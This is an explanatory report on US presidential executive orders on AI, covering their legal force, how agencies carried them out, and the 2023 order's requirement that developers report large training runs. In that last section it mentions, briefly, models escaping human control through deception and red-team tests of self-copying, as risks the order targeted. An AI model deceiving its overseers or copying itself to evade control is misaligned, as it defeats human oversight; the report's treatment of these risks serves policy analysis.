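# Can an executive order make AI development safer? US presidential orders on AI and what came of them

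## How an executive order could reach an AI developer

An executive order is a signed instruction from the US president to officials of the executive branch. Presidents have used such orders to set federal policy on artificial intelligence since February 2019. Congress has passed no general law on the safety of the most advanced AI models in that time. The orders have dealt with research budgets, the government's own use of AI, data centers, exports and state laws. Two of them, signed in October 2023 and June 2026, dealt with the dangers of the most capable models. The companies that train those models, known as frontier developers, include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They are private firms and do not work for the president, so an order changes what they do only through a rule, an older statute, a contract, an agreement, or their wish to stay on good terms with the White House.

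### What an executive order is

The president's power to issue executive orders is no longer in dispute, though the Constitution does not mention them and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises members of Congress, traces the practice back to George Washington, who asked the heads of departments for an account of their affairs. Later presidents used orders to desegregate the armed forces, intern Japanese Americans, and set up advisory committees.

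Under a procedure that President Kennedy set in 1962, a draft executive order goes to the Office of Management and Budget, which circulates it among the agencies concerned. Justice Department lawyers then check its form and legality. Three drafts and three rounds of comment are common. Presidents can skip this procedure without legal consequence, and have done so for some important orders. The Supreme Court has also held that the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how agencies make decisions, does not allow direct review of the president's own actions. A president can therefore sign an AI order without public comment or a vote. The agency that carries out the order has less freedom, because people harmed by its action can sue, and a court can set aside an action that conflicts with a statute.

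An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but any successor can revoke it quickly, without consulting Congress or the courts. Richards gave the example of an order requiring federal contractors to post workplace notices about union membership: George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Obama revoked that order in 2009.

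AI orders have already been through one such reversal. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 ("the 2023 order") gave tasks to more than twenty federal agencies, with deadlines of 30 to 365 days, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed a replacement, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, which directed his advisers to write an action plan and review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order. Biden had also signed an order on AI infrastructure in his last week in office. Trump revoked it six months later, in one of three July 2025 orders summarized in Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI*. Trump's own first-term orders have lasted longer, and the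 White House's *AI Action Plan* page still listed both in mid-2026.

| Date | Order | What it asked for | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 11, 2019 | Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence | Agencies to favor AI research in their budgets and open up federal data and computing | In force |
| Dec 3, 2020 | Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government | Agencies to follow common principles and list their own uses of AI | In force |
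| Oct 30, 2023 | Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence (the 2023 order) | Agencies to write standards, guidance and rules; some developers to report to the government | Trump revoked it on Jan 20, 2025 |
| Jan 14, 2025 | Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure | Agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers | Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025 |
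| Jan 23, 2025 | Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence | An action plan within 180 days; a review of measures taken under the 2023 order | In force; the White House has published the plan |
| July 23, 2025 | Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure | Faster permits, federal land and financial support for data centers | In force |
| July 23, 2025 | Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack | Commerce Department support for exports of American AI | In force |
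| July 23, 2025 | Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government | Agencies to buy only language models that meet neutrality principles | In force |
| Nov 24, 2025 | Launching the Genesis Mission | Energy Department to apply AI to scientific research | In force; the department is making awards |
| Dec 2025 | Order on a national AI policy framework | Agencies to challenge state AI laws and work toward a federal standard | In force |
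| June 2, 2026 | Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (the June 2026 order) | Stronger cyber defense; voluntary government review of some models before release | In force |
| Sept 29, 2026 | Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence | Agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI; a draft definition for Congress | In force; agencies follow it unevenly |

Most entries in the third column are instructions to agencies. Even the 2023 order, the most ambitious of the orders, applies mainly to the government, according to its entry in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws and policies (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

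### Where its legal force comes from

An executive order has the force of law if it rests on a power the president holds. In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Supreme Court that the president's authority "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". During the Korean War, President Truman, facing a steelworkers' strike, had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued and won. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected that method of settling labor disputes five years earlier.

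Courts now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion than on Black's. Jackson sorted presidential acts into three categories based on what Congress had done.

1. Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. The president then has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate, and a challenger faces the strongest of presumptions.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory.
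3. The act conflicts with what Congress wants. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb", since he can rely only on his own constitutional powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure here.

An AI order that makes demands on a company is legally safest in the first category. The statute usually proposed is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry, and gather information from it, for national defense. Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic, and Biden relied on it for the 2023 order's demand that developers report on large training runs. The second category offers weaker support. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), the Supreme Court accepted that the president could set aside public land without authority from a statute, largely because presidents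 had already issued at least 252 such orders and Congress had never objected. A president defending an AI order could not cite a comparable history.

Jackson thought his grouping somewhat over-simplified, and the subject of an order also matters. Richards observed that presidents generally get more leeway on national security and foreign affairs than on domestic questions. That gives an administration a reason to present AI policy as security policy, though doing so does not replace a statute where one is required. Congress can also authorize an order after the fact. In *United States v. Alaska* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress had ratified a 1923 order on a petroleum reserve through a later statute, even though the order's original basis was doubtful.

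### What an order cannot do alone

A president cannot create a fine by signing an order. To penalize a developer for releasing an untested model, an official would need a statute, passed by Congress, that covers the conduct and sets the penalty.

Congress also controls federal spending. In 2017 Trump ordered agencies to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. A federal appeals court struck the order down in *San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), because the Constitution gives the president no spending power and Congress had not authorized him to make the grants conditional on that cooperation. An AI order can direct an agency to spend existing funds on model testing if the law that provided them allows it, but it cannot create a new budget for the work.

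An executive order does not displace state law by itself, either. The Constitution ranks federal statutes and treaties above state law, but a president's instruction to his own staff is not a statute or a treaty. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the president had issued a memorandum telling state courts to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. The Supreme Court held that the memorandum had no legal effect because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to issue it. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws accordingly works through agencies, and signing it left those laws in force. The law firm Miller Johnson's *New Executive Order Promotes Minimally Burdensome Federal Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* lists the agencies' tasks: set conditions on broadband funding for states, issue a policy statement on consumer protection law, and open a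 proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

The September 2026 order on vocabulary shows whom an executive order binds. Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their official documents, to the "maximum extent permitted by law". As the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) noted in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, existing statutes keep the old term unless Congress amends them. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order to keep state agencies on the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would ignore the new one. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand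 causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that federal officials had mostly complied, though a State Department page used both terms. The change was still incomplete after two months, although wording is about the easiest thing a president can ask his own staff to change.

### The fine print of the June 2026 order

Presidents usually end an order with clauses that limit it. Section 5 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), contains typical examples.

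Agencies are to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". The first condition means that a statute overrides the order wherever the two conflict, and that an agency's lawyers may refuse a step for which they find no authority. The second means that a task may have to wait for money. One task was to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had made no specific funding request for it for fiscal year 2027, and that the order relied on existing appropriations.

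A third clause denies that the order creates any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. If an agency misses a deadline or meets it with poor work, neither a member of the public nor a rival developer can use the order to sue it. Enforcement falls to the president and his staff, who may have other priorities by then.

Section 3(c), which is specific to AI, rules out reading the section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The 2023 order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), limited its reach by defining "agency" to exclude the independent regulatory agencies. Its commands to agencies therefore did not cover the Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices.

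### Five routes from an order to a company

The president can tell an agency to write a rule for AI developers, and the agency then looks for a statute that lets it. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule with the force of law. A developer that breaks the rule faces whatever penalties the statute provides. This is the most durable route, because revoking the order does not by itself repeal a finished rule. But it is slow, and a new president can drop an unfinished rule.

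An executive order can tell an agency to use a power it already has under a statute, for instance by requiring information from a company under the Defense Production Act. Such a demand can arrive within weeks, and it binds the company that receives it. But Congress wrote the older statutes for steel, machine tools and munitions, so a company can argue in court that they do not cover an AI model.

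**Purchasing conditions.** The federal government is a large customer, and a president can tell agencies what terms to put in their contracts, as Trump did in his July 2025 order on "woke AI". A developer must accept the terms to get the contract but is free to sell elsewhere. Courts can also block such orders. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred contracts with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers.

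An order can set up a **voluntary scheme**, in which an agency offers testing, information or early warning and developers decide whether to take part. Under the scheme set up by the June 2026 order, a company may show certain models to the government before release. CRS warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, but *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, described the scheme as having "mandatory implications". Participation could become mandatory in practice because a company that also needs federal contracts or export licenses may not feel free to refuse.

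A president can also publicly ask companies to make safety commitments. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). No statute backs such a pledge. A company that breaks one risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure, which may matter a lot or very little depending on who is president and what else the company wants from him.

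An order can use several routes at once, and they can support one another. For example, voluntary testing may later become a contract requirement or the model for a statute.

### Three kinds of result, and a test of cause

People who say that an AI order "worked" may mean that the agency did the task, that the developer changed its conduct, or that the risk fell. Each claim needs its own evidence, because showing one does not establish the next.

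Officials had until August 1, 2026 to design the review scheme in the June 2026 order. Producing a design by then would complete the task, even if no developer ever used it. If a developer then hands over a model and delays its release for 30 days while government testers examine it, the developer has changed its conduct. But the public is no safer if the testers find nothing new or the company releases the model unaltered. The risk falls only if the review leads to a useful result, such as the repair of a weakness the company had missed, or a warning that lets a hospital or bank patch its software in time.

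Agency work is the easiest of the three to check because it leaves dated documents. Developers' conduct is harder to check because much of what they do before a release is confidential. Reduced risk is the hardest to show because the evidence would be an accident or attack that did not happen. Claims of success therefore tend to rest on completed agency tasks, and an administration can complete many of these without any AI company changing what it does.

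A developer that changes its conduct after an order might have done so anyway. Frontier developers have other reasons to test models and secure their systems, because customers ask for it, lawsuits are expensive, and some state and foreign laws require it. If a company ran safety tests in September 2023 and again that December, the December tests are not evidence that the 2023 order had any effect. CRS noted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Testing that either company allowed after June 2026 may therefore have little to do with the June 2026 order.

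A claim that an order changed a company's conduct is more believable if the conduct begins soon after the order and burdens the company, if similar companies that the order did not reach behave differently, or if the conduct stops when a president revokes the order. Companies' own explanations are weaker evidence, because a company may want to flatter the White House or take the credit itself. An order may also get a company to act sooner than it had planned, or to let outsiders see tests it would otherwise have kept private. These are effects too, though smaller than causing the tests in the first place.

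## Whether agencies do what AI orders tell them

Federal agencies complete some of the tasks in presidents' AI orders, but others are late, undone or undocumented. By late 2022, researchers at Stanford University could confirm the completion of fewer than a third of the tasks in the 2019 and 2020 orders. For the 2023 order, they confirmed the completion of 71 percent of the tasks due in the first six months. Most tasks in these orders are to write a document, set up a committee or plan hiring, and few require anything of AI developers.

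### How an order becomes a list of tasks

One task in Biden's 2023 order shows how agencies usually carry out such tasks. The order gave the commerce secretary 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidelines for developing AI safely. NIST asked the public for information in December 2023, held a workshop in January and published drafts for comment on April 29. The White House listed the drafts in a progress report the same day. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) logged these steps in a public spreadsheet, which still listed the task as in progress when it was last updated in June.

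The order contained 150 such tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), and more than 50 federal bodies had to lead at least one. The president's own offices had 25 and the Commerce Department had 24. Another 13 went to all agencies or to loosely defined groups of them. All but 42 of the tasks had a deadline, almost always within a year.

Stanford HAI suggested that the deadlines were short partly because agencies had already begun much of the work. Agencies also often write their own instructions. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige studied a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 executive orders issued from 1937 through 2004. Yeatman's *Is Presidential Administration Harder for Republican Presidents?* quotes a statistic that agencies outside the president's office wrote some 44 to 49 percent of orders almost entirely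 by themselves. An agency that drafts its own orders may just want the president's backing for work it would have done anyway.

### The 2019 and 2020 orders

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) made the first systematic count in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*. They listed every requirement for officials in Trump's two first-term AI orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020, and found 45 that had no deadline or whose deadline had passed. In October and November 2022, they searched for public evidence of whether each had been met. They counted late reports as done and marked a requirement as unknown if the public record was inconclusive.

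Researchers could confirm that agencies had met 9 of the 23 requirements in the 2019 order and 2 of the 16 in the 2020 order. They could not tell either way for 25 of the 39, so they acknowledged that the true completion rate was probably higher than the confirmed one. But some of the missing work was supposed to be public, which makes its absence harder to excuse.

Trump's 2019 order told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, to issue guidance on regulating AI by August 2019. OMB issued it in November 2020. Agencies with regulatory powers then had until May 17, 2021 to publish a plan listing the statutes under which they could regulate AI and any rules they were considering. This requirement came closer than anything else in the two orders to preparing rules for private companies. Lawrence and colleagues thought it covered 41 agencies, of which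 5 had published a plan by November 2022. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 statutes and four planned regulatory actions. The Energy Department wrote "None" in every section. The Transportation, Commerce and Homeland Security departments had not published plans.

The figure of 41 is an estimate, because no official had published a list of the agencies covered. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the responsible White House committee and got no answer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, later found that the White House science office had never told agencies which of them had to comply. GAO recommended that the office send out a list, and the office disagreed.

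The 2020 order required agencies to publish yearly inventories of their uses of AI. Lawrence and colleagues looked for inventories from 220 agencies and sub-agencies and found none for 168 of them. Some of these may have had no AI to report, so the researchers also checked 49 bodies that an earlier study had shown to be using it, and found that 23 had published no inventory. Some published inventories were also incomplete. Customs and Border Protection runs a facial recognition system for travelers and has a public website about it, but its parent department left the system out of its inventory.

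A year later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found somewhat better compliance. GAO examined 23 large civilian agencies and could question their officials. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five gave complete information on each use. Two had listed systems they later decided were not AI. Ten agencies had met all the requirements that applied to them, twelve had met some, and one was exempt. GAO made 35 recommendations. In response, the Agriculture Department said it would finish its plan on regulating AI by December 2024, about three and a half years after the plan was due.

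### The 2023 order

Biden's White House published regular fact sheets on its progress, which earlier administrations had not done for their AI orders, and outsiders could check the claims in them. At 90 days the White House reported that agencies had completed all 21 tasks then due. Using only evidence separate from the fact sheet, Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed that 11 were complete and 8 were in progress. The researchers found no conclusive evidence on the other two. For one of these, the White House said the Transportation Department had set up a new working group on AI, but the researchers could find no other trace of it.

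Some of the evidence was missing for a good reason. The Department of Homeland Security withheld details of agencies' assessments of the dangers of AI in critical infrastructure because publishing them might have helped an attacker.

At 180 days the White House again said agencies had completed every task, this time all 69. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* confirmed 49. Its count ends in June 2024, so it does not cover the order's last seven months. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined only 13 of the order's requirements on management and hiring and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them.

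| Tasks counted | Who counted | Done | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order, as of November 2022 | Lawrence and colleagues | 9 of 23 | 13 unknown, 1 not done |
| 2020 order, as of November 2022 | Lawrence and colleagues | 2 of 16 | 12 unknown, 2 not done |
| AI in Government Act, as of November 2022 | Lawrence and colleagues | 1 of 6 | 1 unknown, 4 not done |
| 2023 order, tasks due within 90 days | Stanford HAI | 11 of 21 | 8 in progress, 2 without evidence |
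| 2023 order, tasks due within 180 days | Stanford HAI | 49 of 69 | 11 in progress, 9 without evidence |
| 2023 order, all tasks, at 180 days | Stanford HAI | 54 of 150 | 25 in progress; many others not yet due |
| 2023 order, 13 selected tasks, as of June 2024 | GAO | 13 of 13 | None |

Much of the difference between these assessments comes from which tasks they covered and what evidence they used. GAO picked requirements that were due by March 2024 and had "clear deliverables", which are the ones an agency is most likely to finish. It could also read internal documents and interview the officials in charge, while Stanford's researchers had only public material. The White House was assessing its own work.

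These differences do not explain all of the improvement between the orders. Among tasks with deadlines, Lawrence and colleagues confirmed 7 of 22 as complete for the 2019 and 2020 orders, about two years or more after signing. Stanford HAI, which required similar public proof, confirmed 49 of 69 for the 2023 order after six months. The researchers credited clearer definitions, named officials, and pressure from Congress, which had held hearings after the earlier findings. But some of the rise may reflect agencies publicizing work they would once have done without announcing it.

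### Reports, guidance and rules

Stanford HAI sorted the 150 tasks by subject and deadline. Sorting them by legal force gives a less flattering picture of the order's reach.

Many tasks called for a report, a plan, a new committee or a change in hiring. Recruiting AI specialists into government accounted for 21 of the 150 tasks, more than any other subject. The 13 tasks that GAO checked were all internal, and officials could complete them without contacting an AI developer. Three were to set up a council or task force, two were only to "consider" something, and the rest were guidance to agencies and steps toward hiring.

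Whether guidance is binding depends on who receives it. NIST's guidelines advise developers, who are free to ignore them. OMB memos bind agencies and affect developers only as suppliers to the government.

The few tasks that involved binding rules were also the hardest to count as done. The White House said in January 2024 that the task of requiring developers' reports under the Defense Production Act was complete. Stanford HAI marked it as in progress because the Commerce Department had not said which companies had to comply. The permanent reporting rule was never finished. Biden also told Commerce to propose a rule requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. Commerce did, so the White House was right to list the task as implemented, but companies don't have to follow a proposed rule.

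Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan has produced the same pattern. The Wilson Center, a think tank, reviewed the plan's 103 recommendations in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). As of August 27, 2026, the administration had completed 7 and partly carried out 54, while 9 were in progress and 33 could not be publicly verified. Agencies made the most progress on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document.

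### What became of the budget office's memo

Biden's order also told OMB to write guidance on agencies' own use of AI. OMB issued it in March 2024 as memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, and GAO recorded the task as done. But agencies still had to carry out the guidance, which required minimum safeguards for any AI system that affected the public's safety or rights.

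By December 1, 2024, an agency had to put the safeguards in place for each such system, stop using it, obtain a waiver from a particular safeguard, or get an extension of up to a year, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The trade publication MeriTalk reported that extension requests were due by October 15. Agencies also had to report how they tested and monitored these systems, whether they had consulted the people affected, and what they were doing about discrimination.

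An agency that did nothing to meet these obligations was supposed to switch the system off. The memo also required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and publish plans for complying. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (January 2025) reviewed the appointments, plans and budgets, and concluded that agencies had taken significant steps to organize their AI leadership, though compliance still needed attention from senior officials.

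Trump revoked the 2023 order 50 days after the December deadline, when an agency with a full one-year extension would still have had more than ten months left. OMB then withdrew M-24-10 as well, as Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* notes. OMB replaced it with two new memos, one on using AI and one on buying it, which GAO described as guides to "accelerating" both.

The new purchasing memo, M-25-22, set another deadline, giving agencies until December 29, 2025 to bring their policies into line with it. In April 2026, GAO found that agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases (Nextgov, *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition*, 2026). Wilson Center noted that one of the four agencies at fault was the General Services Administration, which runs the shared repository where the lessons are supposed to go. GAO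 also reported that, as of January 2026, OMB's guidance fully addressed two of the ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

The inventories have continued through all of this, partly because a 2022 statute made them a legal requirement. Agencies now file them more reliably than they did in 2022, but they disclose less about common tools. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) compared the last two rounds. In 2024 agencies described individual uses of commercial AI, while in 2025 they answered yes or no to a list of 20 tasks. The share reporting that they used AI to summarize long reports rose from 39.0 to 86.7 percent, partly, it seems, because a single yes now covers the whole agency. Microsoft Copilot appeared in the answers of 37 of 45 agencies, but the answers didn't include what data it handled or who supervised it, and an agency could meet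 the requirement in full without disclosing either.

### What research on other orders has found

Like other executive orders, AI orders have gone partly unfulfilled. Kennedy (2014), in *Executive orders are not always effective and presidential attempts to gain control*, used data on orders from 1989 to 2011. He counted an agency as responding only if it published a final rule that cited the order as part of its authority. By that strict measure, the chance that any given order would be carried out was just under 2.5 percent.

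That figure understates compliance, since many orders need no rule. An order creating an advisory committee, for example, would count as a failure even if the committee met regularly. When the president named the agency, the likelihood of a response rose to about 8.5 percent. When he asked for a formal rule, it rose to about 35 percent, and when he did both, to just over 67 percent, which still left about a third of instructions without a rule. Kennedy's original article, *‘Do This! Do That!’ and Nothing Will Happen*, covered ten agencies, and its results may not apply to all the others. Presidents may also ask for a rule mainly when they know the agency is willing to write one, in which case the request itself would explain less of the increase.

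Kennedy also tested whether politics affected agencies' responses. An agency's general ideological leaning made no noticeable difference, but agencies were less likely to respond if their head was at odds with the president. Agencies with a higher share of political appointees also responded less often. Kennedy suggested that these agencies might be less competently run, but called this speculation.

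Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025) returned to the question in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, using 103 orders issued between 1988 and 2004. Helping to write an order generally had little effect by itself on whether an agency carried it out. But agencies better shielded from presidential control responded less to orders drawn up without them. Agencies were more likely to respond when the instructions were specific and when they had the capacity to do the work.

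### Why tasks go undone

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a lack of capacity. Agencies did not have enough technical staff or committed leaders, and vague instructions made the problem worse. Hiring figures partly support this explanation. About 60 percent of new machine learning PhD graduates in 2020 went into industry and less than 2 percent into government. As a remedy, Congress had told the government's personnel office to create a job category for AI specialists by July 2022, but GAO found in May 2024 that the office still had not done so.

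Yet many of the missed tasks needed hardly any expertise. Someone in the White House could have written the list of agencies covered by the 2019 order in an afternoon. After Stanford released its first findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies published an inventory or stated that they had nothing to report, at least nine months after the deadline. It is unlikely that all eight hired the necessary experts that winter, so they seem to have been late because nobody had been asking for the inventories.

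A lack of money hardly explains why an agency didn't publish a web page, but it may explain why one didn't build or run something. Biden told the Energy Department to carry out its plan for AI testing facilities only as far as "available appropriations" allowed. The Wilson Center found less progress on recommendations that depended on funding from Congress, on construction, or on the agreement of companies and foreign governments.

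The evidence against vague drafting is stronger because Kennedy and Rudalevige found the same effect across many subjects. But precise instructions are not enough. Congress named the responsible offices and set four deadlines in the AI in Government Act, and as of November 2022 the offices had met none of them. For the two orders, Lawrence and colleagues confirmed that agencies had carried out 7 of the 22 tasks with deadlines and 4 of the 17 without. That gap is modest, and it may partly reflect that reports with deadlines are easier to find.

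The evidence best supports lack of follow-up as the reason agencies did not complete what AI orders required. Agencies completed more when the White House published its progress, Stanford checked the claims and Congress held hearings. But the order was also better drafted and the president cared about it, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Simply adding overseers would not solve the problem. GAO counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in force as of July 2025, and ten executive branch groups already had a role in overseeing or advising on them. Checking also encourages agencies to produce whatever the checker counts. Stanford checked whether agencies had published their plans, and the Energy Department's plan passed even though every section said "None."

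Officials also have to guess how long an order will last. Lawrence and colleagues suggested that agencies may put less effort into instructions from a president who is about to leave. Trump signed the 2020 order after losing that year's election, and the agency plans under his 2019 order were due four months into Biden's term. The safeguards in M-24-10 were due seven weeks before Biden left office. Under either president, officials who put off the work had a fair chance of never having to do it.

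## The attempt to require reports on large training runs

Section 4.2 was one of the few parts of the 2023 order that required anything of AI developers. It directed the commerce secretary to make companies report how they were training, protecting and testing their most capable models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sent some companies a compulsory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September. BIS had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

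### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2, published in the Federal Register, gave Commerce 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to start requiring reports. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or that had shown they intended to, had to submit reports about it "on an ongoing basis". Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

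The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The model also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do them well. These tasks included helping a non-expert make a biological or nuclear weapon, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

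Developers had to describe their current and planned training and say who owned and held each model's weights (its trained parameters). They also had to explain how they protected the training process and the weights from attackers. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the stolen copy back.

Finally, developers had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or do something dangerous. These tests were to follow guidance from NIST, due in July 2024. Until that guidance appeared, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help someone obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

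Section 4.2 did not require companies to run any of these tests, meet a safety standard, or get permission before releasing a model. A company with alarming test results had to report them, along with whatever it had done in response, but could then release the model.

### How the thresholds worked

Commerce was supposed to decide which models and clusters were large enough to report, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence. The order set interim thresholds to apply until then, and BIS proposed keeping most of them.

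| | Interim threshold in the 2023 order | BIS proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations in training | Same, but in a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second; network faster than 100 gigabits per second; all machines in one data center | Capacity above 10^20 operations per second; network faster than 300 gigabits per second; no requirement that the machines be in one data center |

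An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The thresholds for models are totals for a whole training run, while the one for clusters is a speed. Developers usually estimate the total for a language model with a simple formula:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with one trillion (10^12) parameters therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 operations per token, and its training run crosses the threshold of 10^26 operations at about 17 trillion tokens. Stopping at 15 trillion tokens would keep the total at about 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold.

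The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower. By the same formula, a model with 10 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

A cluster at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Training runs never reach full speed, and at 40 percent of it the run would take about a month. The cluster threshold therefore covered facilities that could train a reportable model fairly quickly. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so such a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of them.

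Few if any existing models had been trained with that much computation. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024), a Wired article reposted by Stanford Emerging Technology Review, cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that put 10^26 operations slightly above what OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed the real figure. Almost a year after the order, BIS wrote that the threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The threshold was aimed at the next generation of models, so companies had to report even if they were only planning a run.

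### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The order cited the Defense Production Act but did not say which of its powers Commerce should use. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum, identified section 705 as the main one. It lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as he thinks necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. It also expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A 2012 executive order delegated the power to Commerce, which delegated it to BIS. BIS had mostly used it for one-time surveys of particular industries and last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

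On a broad reading, this language easily covers questions to AI developers. The Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production. In its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), BIS argued that makers of aircraft, tanks, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI and would need more capable models to stay competitive. BIS said the government therefore had to know how many American companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and how well they would withstand a cyberattack. It said the government also had to prepare for enemies who might use similar models to develop weapons.

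Others agreed that the Act reaches beyond tanks and munitions. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the Act as a collection of authorities, some narrow and others potentially broad. *The White House Chapter*, from the Center for American Progress, listed the Act among existing powers a president could use to address AI.

Critics argued that Biden had turned a law about supplying the military into a law about regulating software. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, accepted that the wording of section 705 is broad, but argued that it allows the president to collect information only for the Act's own purposes. Presidents had used the Act to get scarce goods produced, such as minerals in the Cold War and ventilators in the pandemic, but AI was not scarce. Mehra thought the reports would mainly help officials design future regulation,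 and that the order rested on vague worries about ethics, transparency and bias.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because the passages Mehra quoted about ethical development and discrimination come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, which introduce all 150 tasks. Section 4.2 itself cites national defense and critical infrastructure, and the tests it names concern bioweapons, hacking and self-replication. Mehra also accepted that a president could require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses if the demand had a concrete link to defense and addressed specific threats. Some of the questions in section 4.2 come close to meeting those conditions.

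Critics also argued that the Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI considered both arguments legally dubious. Section 4.2 did not restrict what a company could build, and the Act's statement of purpose covers peacetime as well as emergencies.

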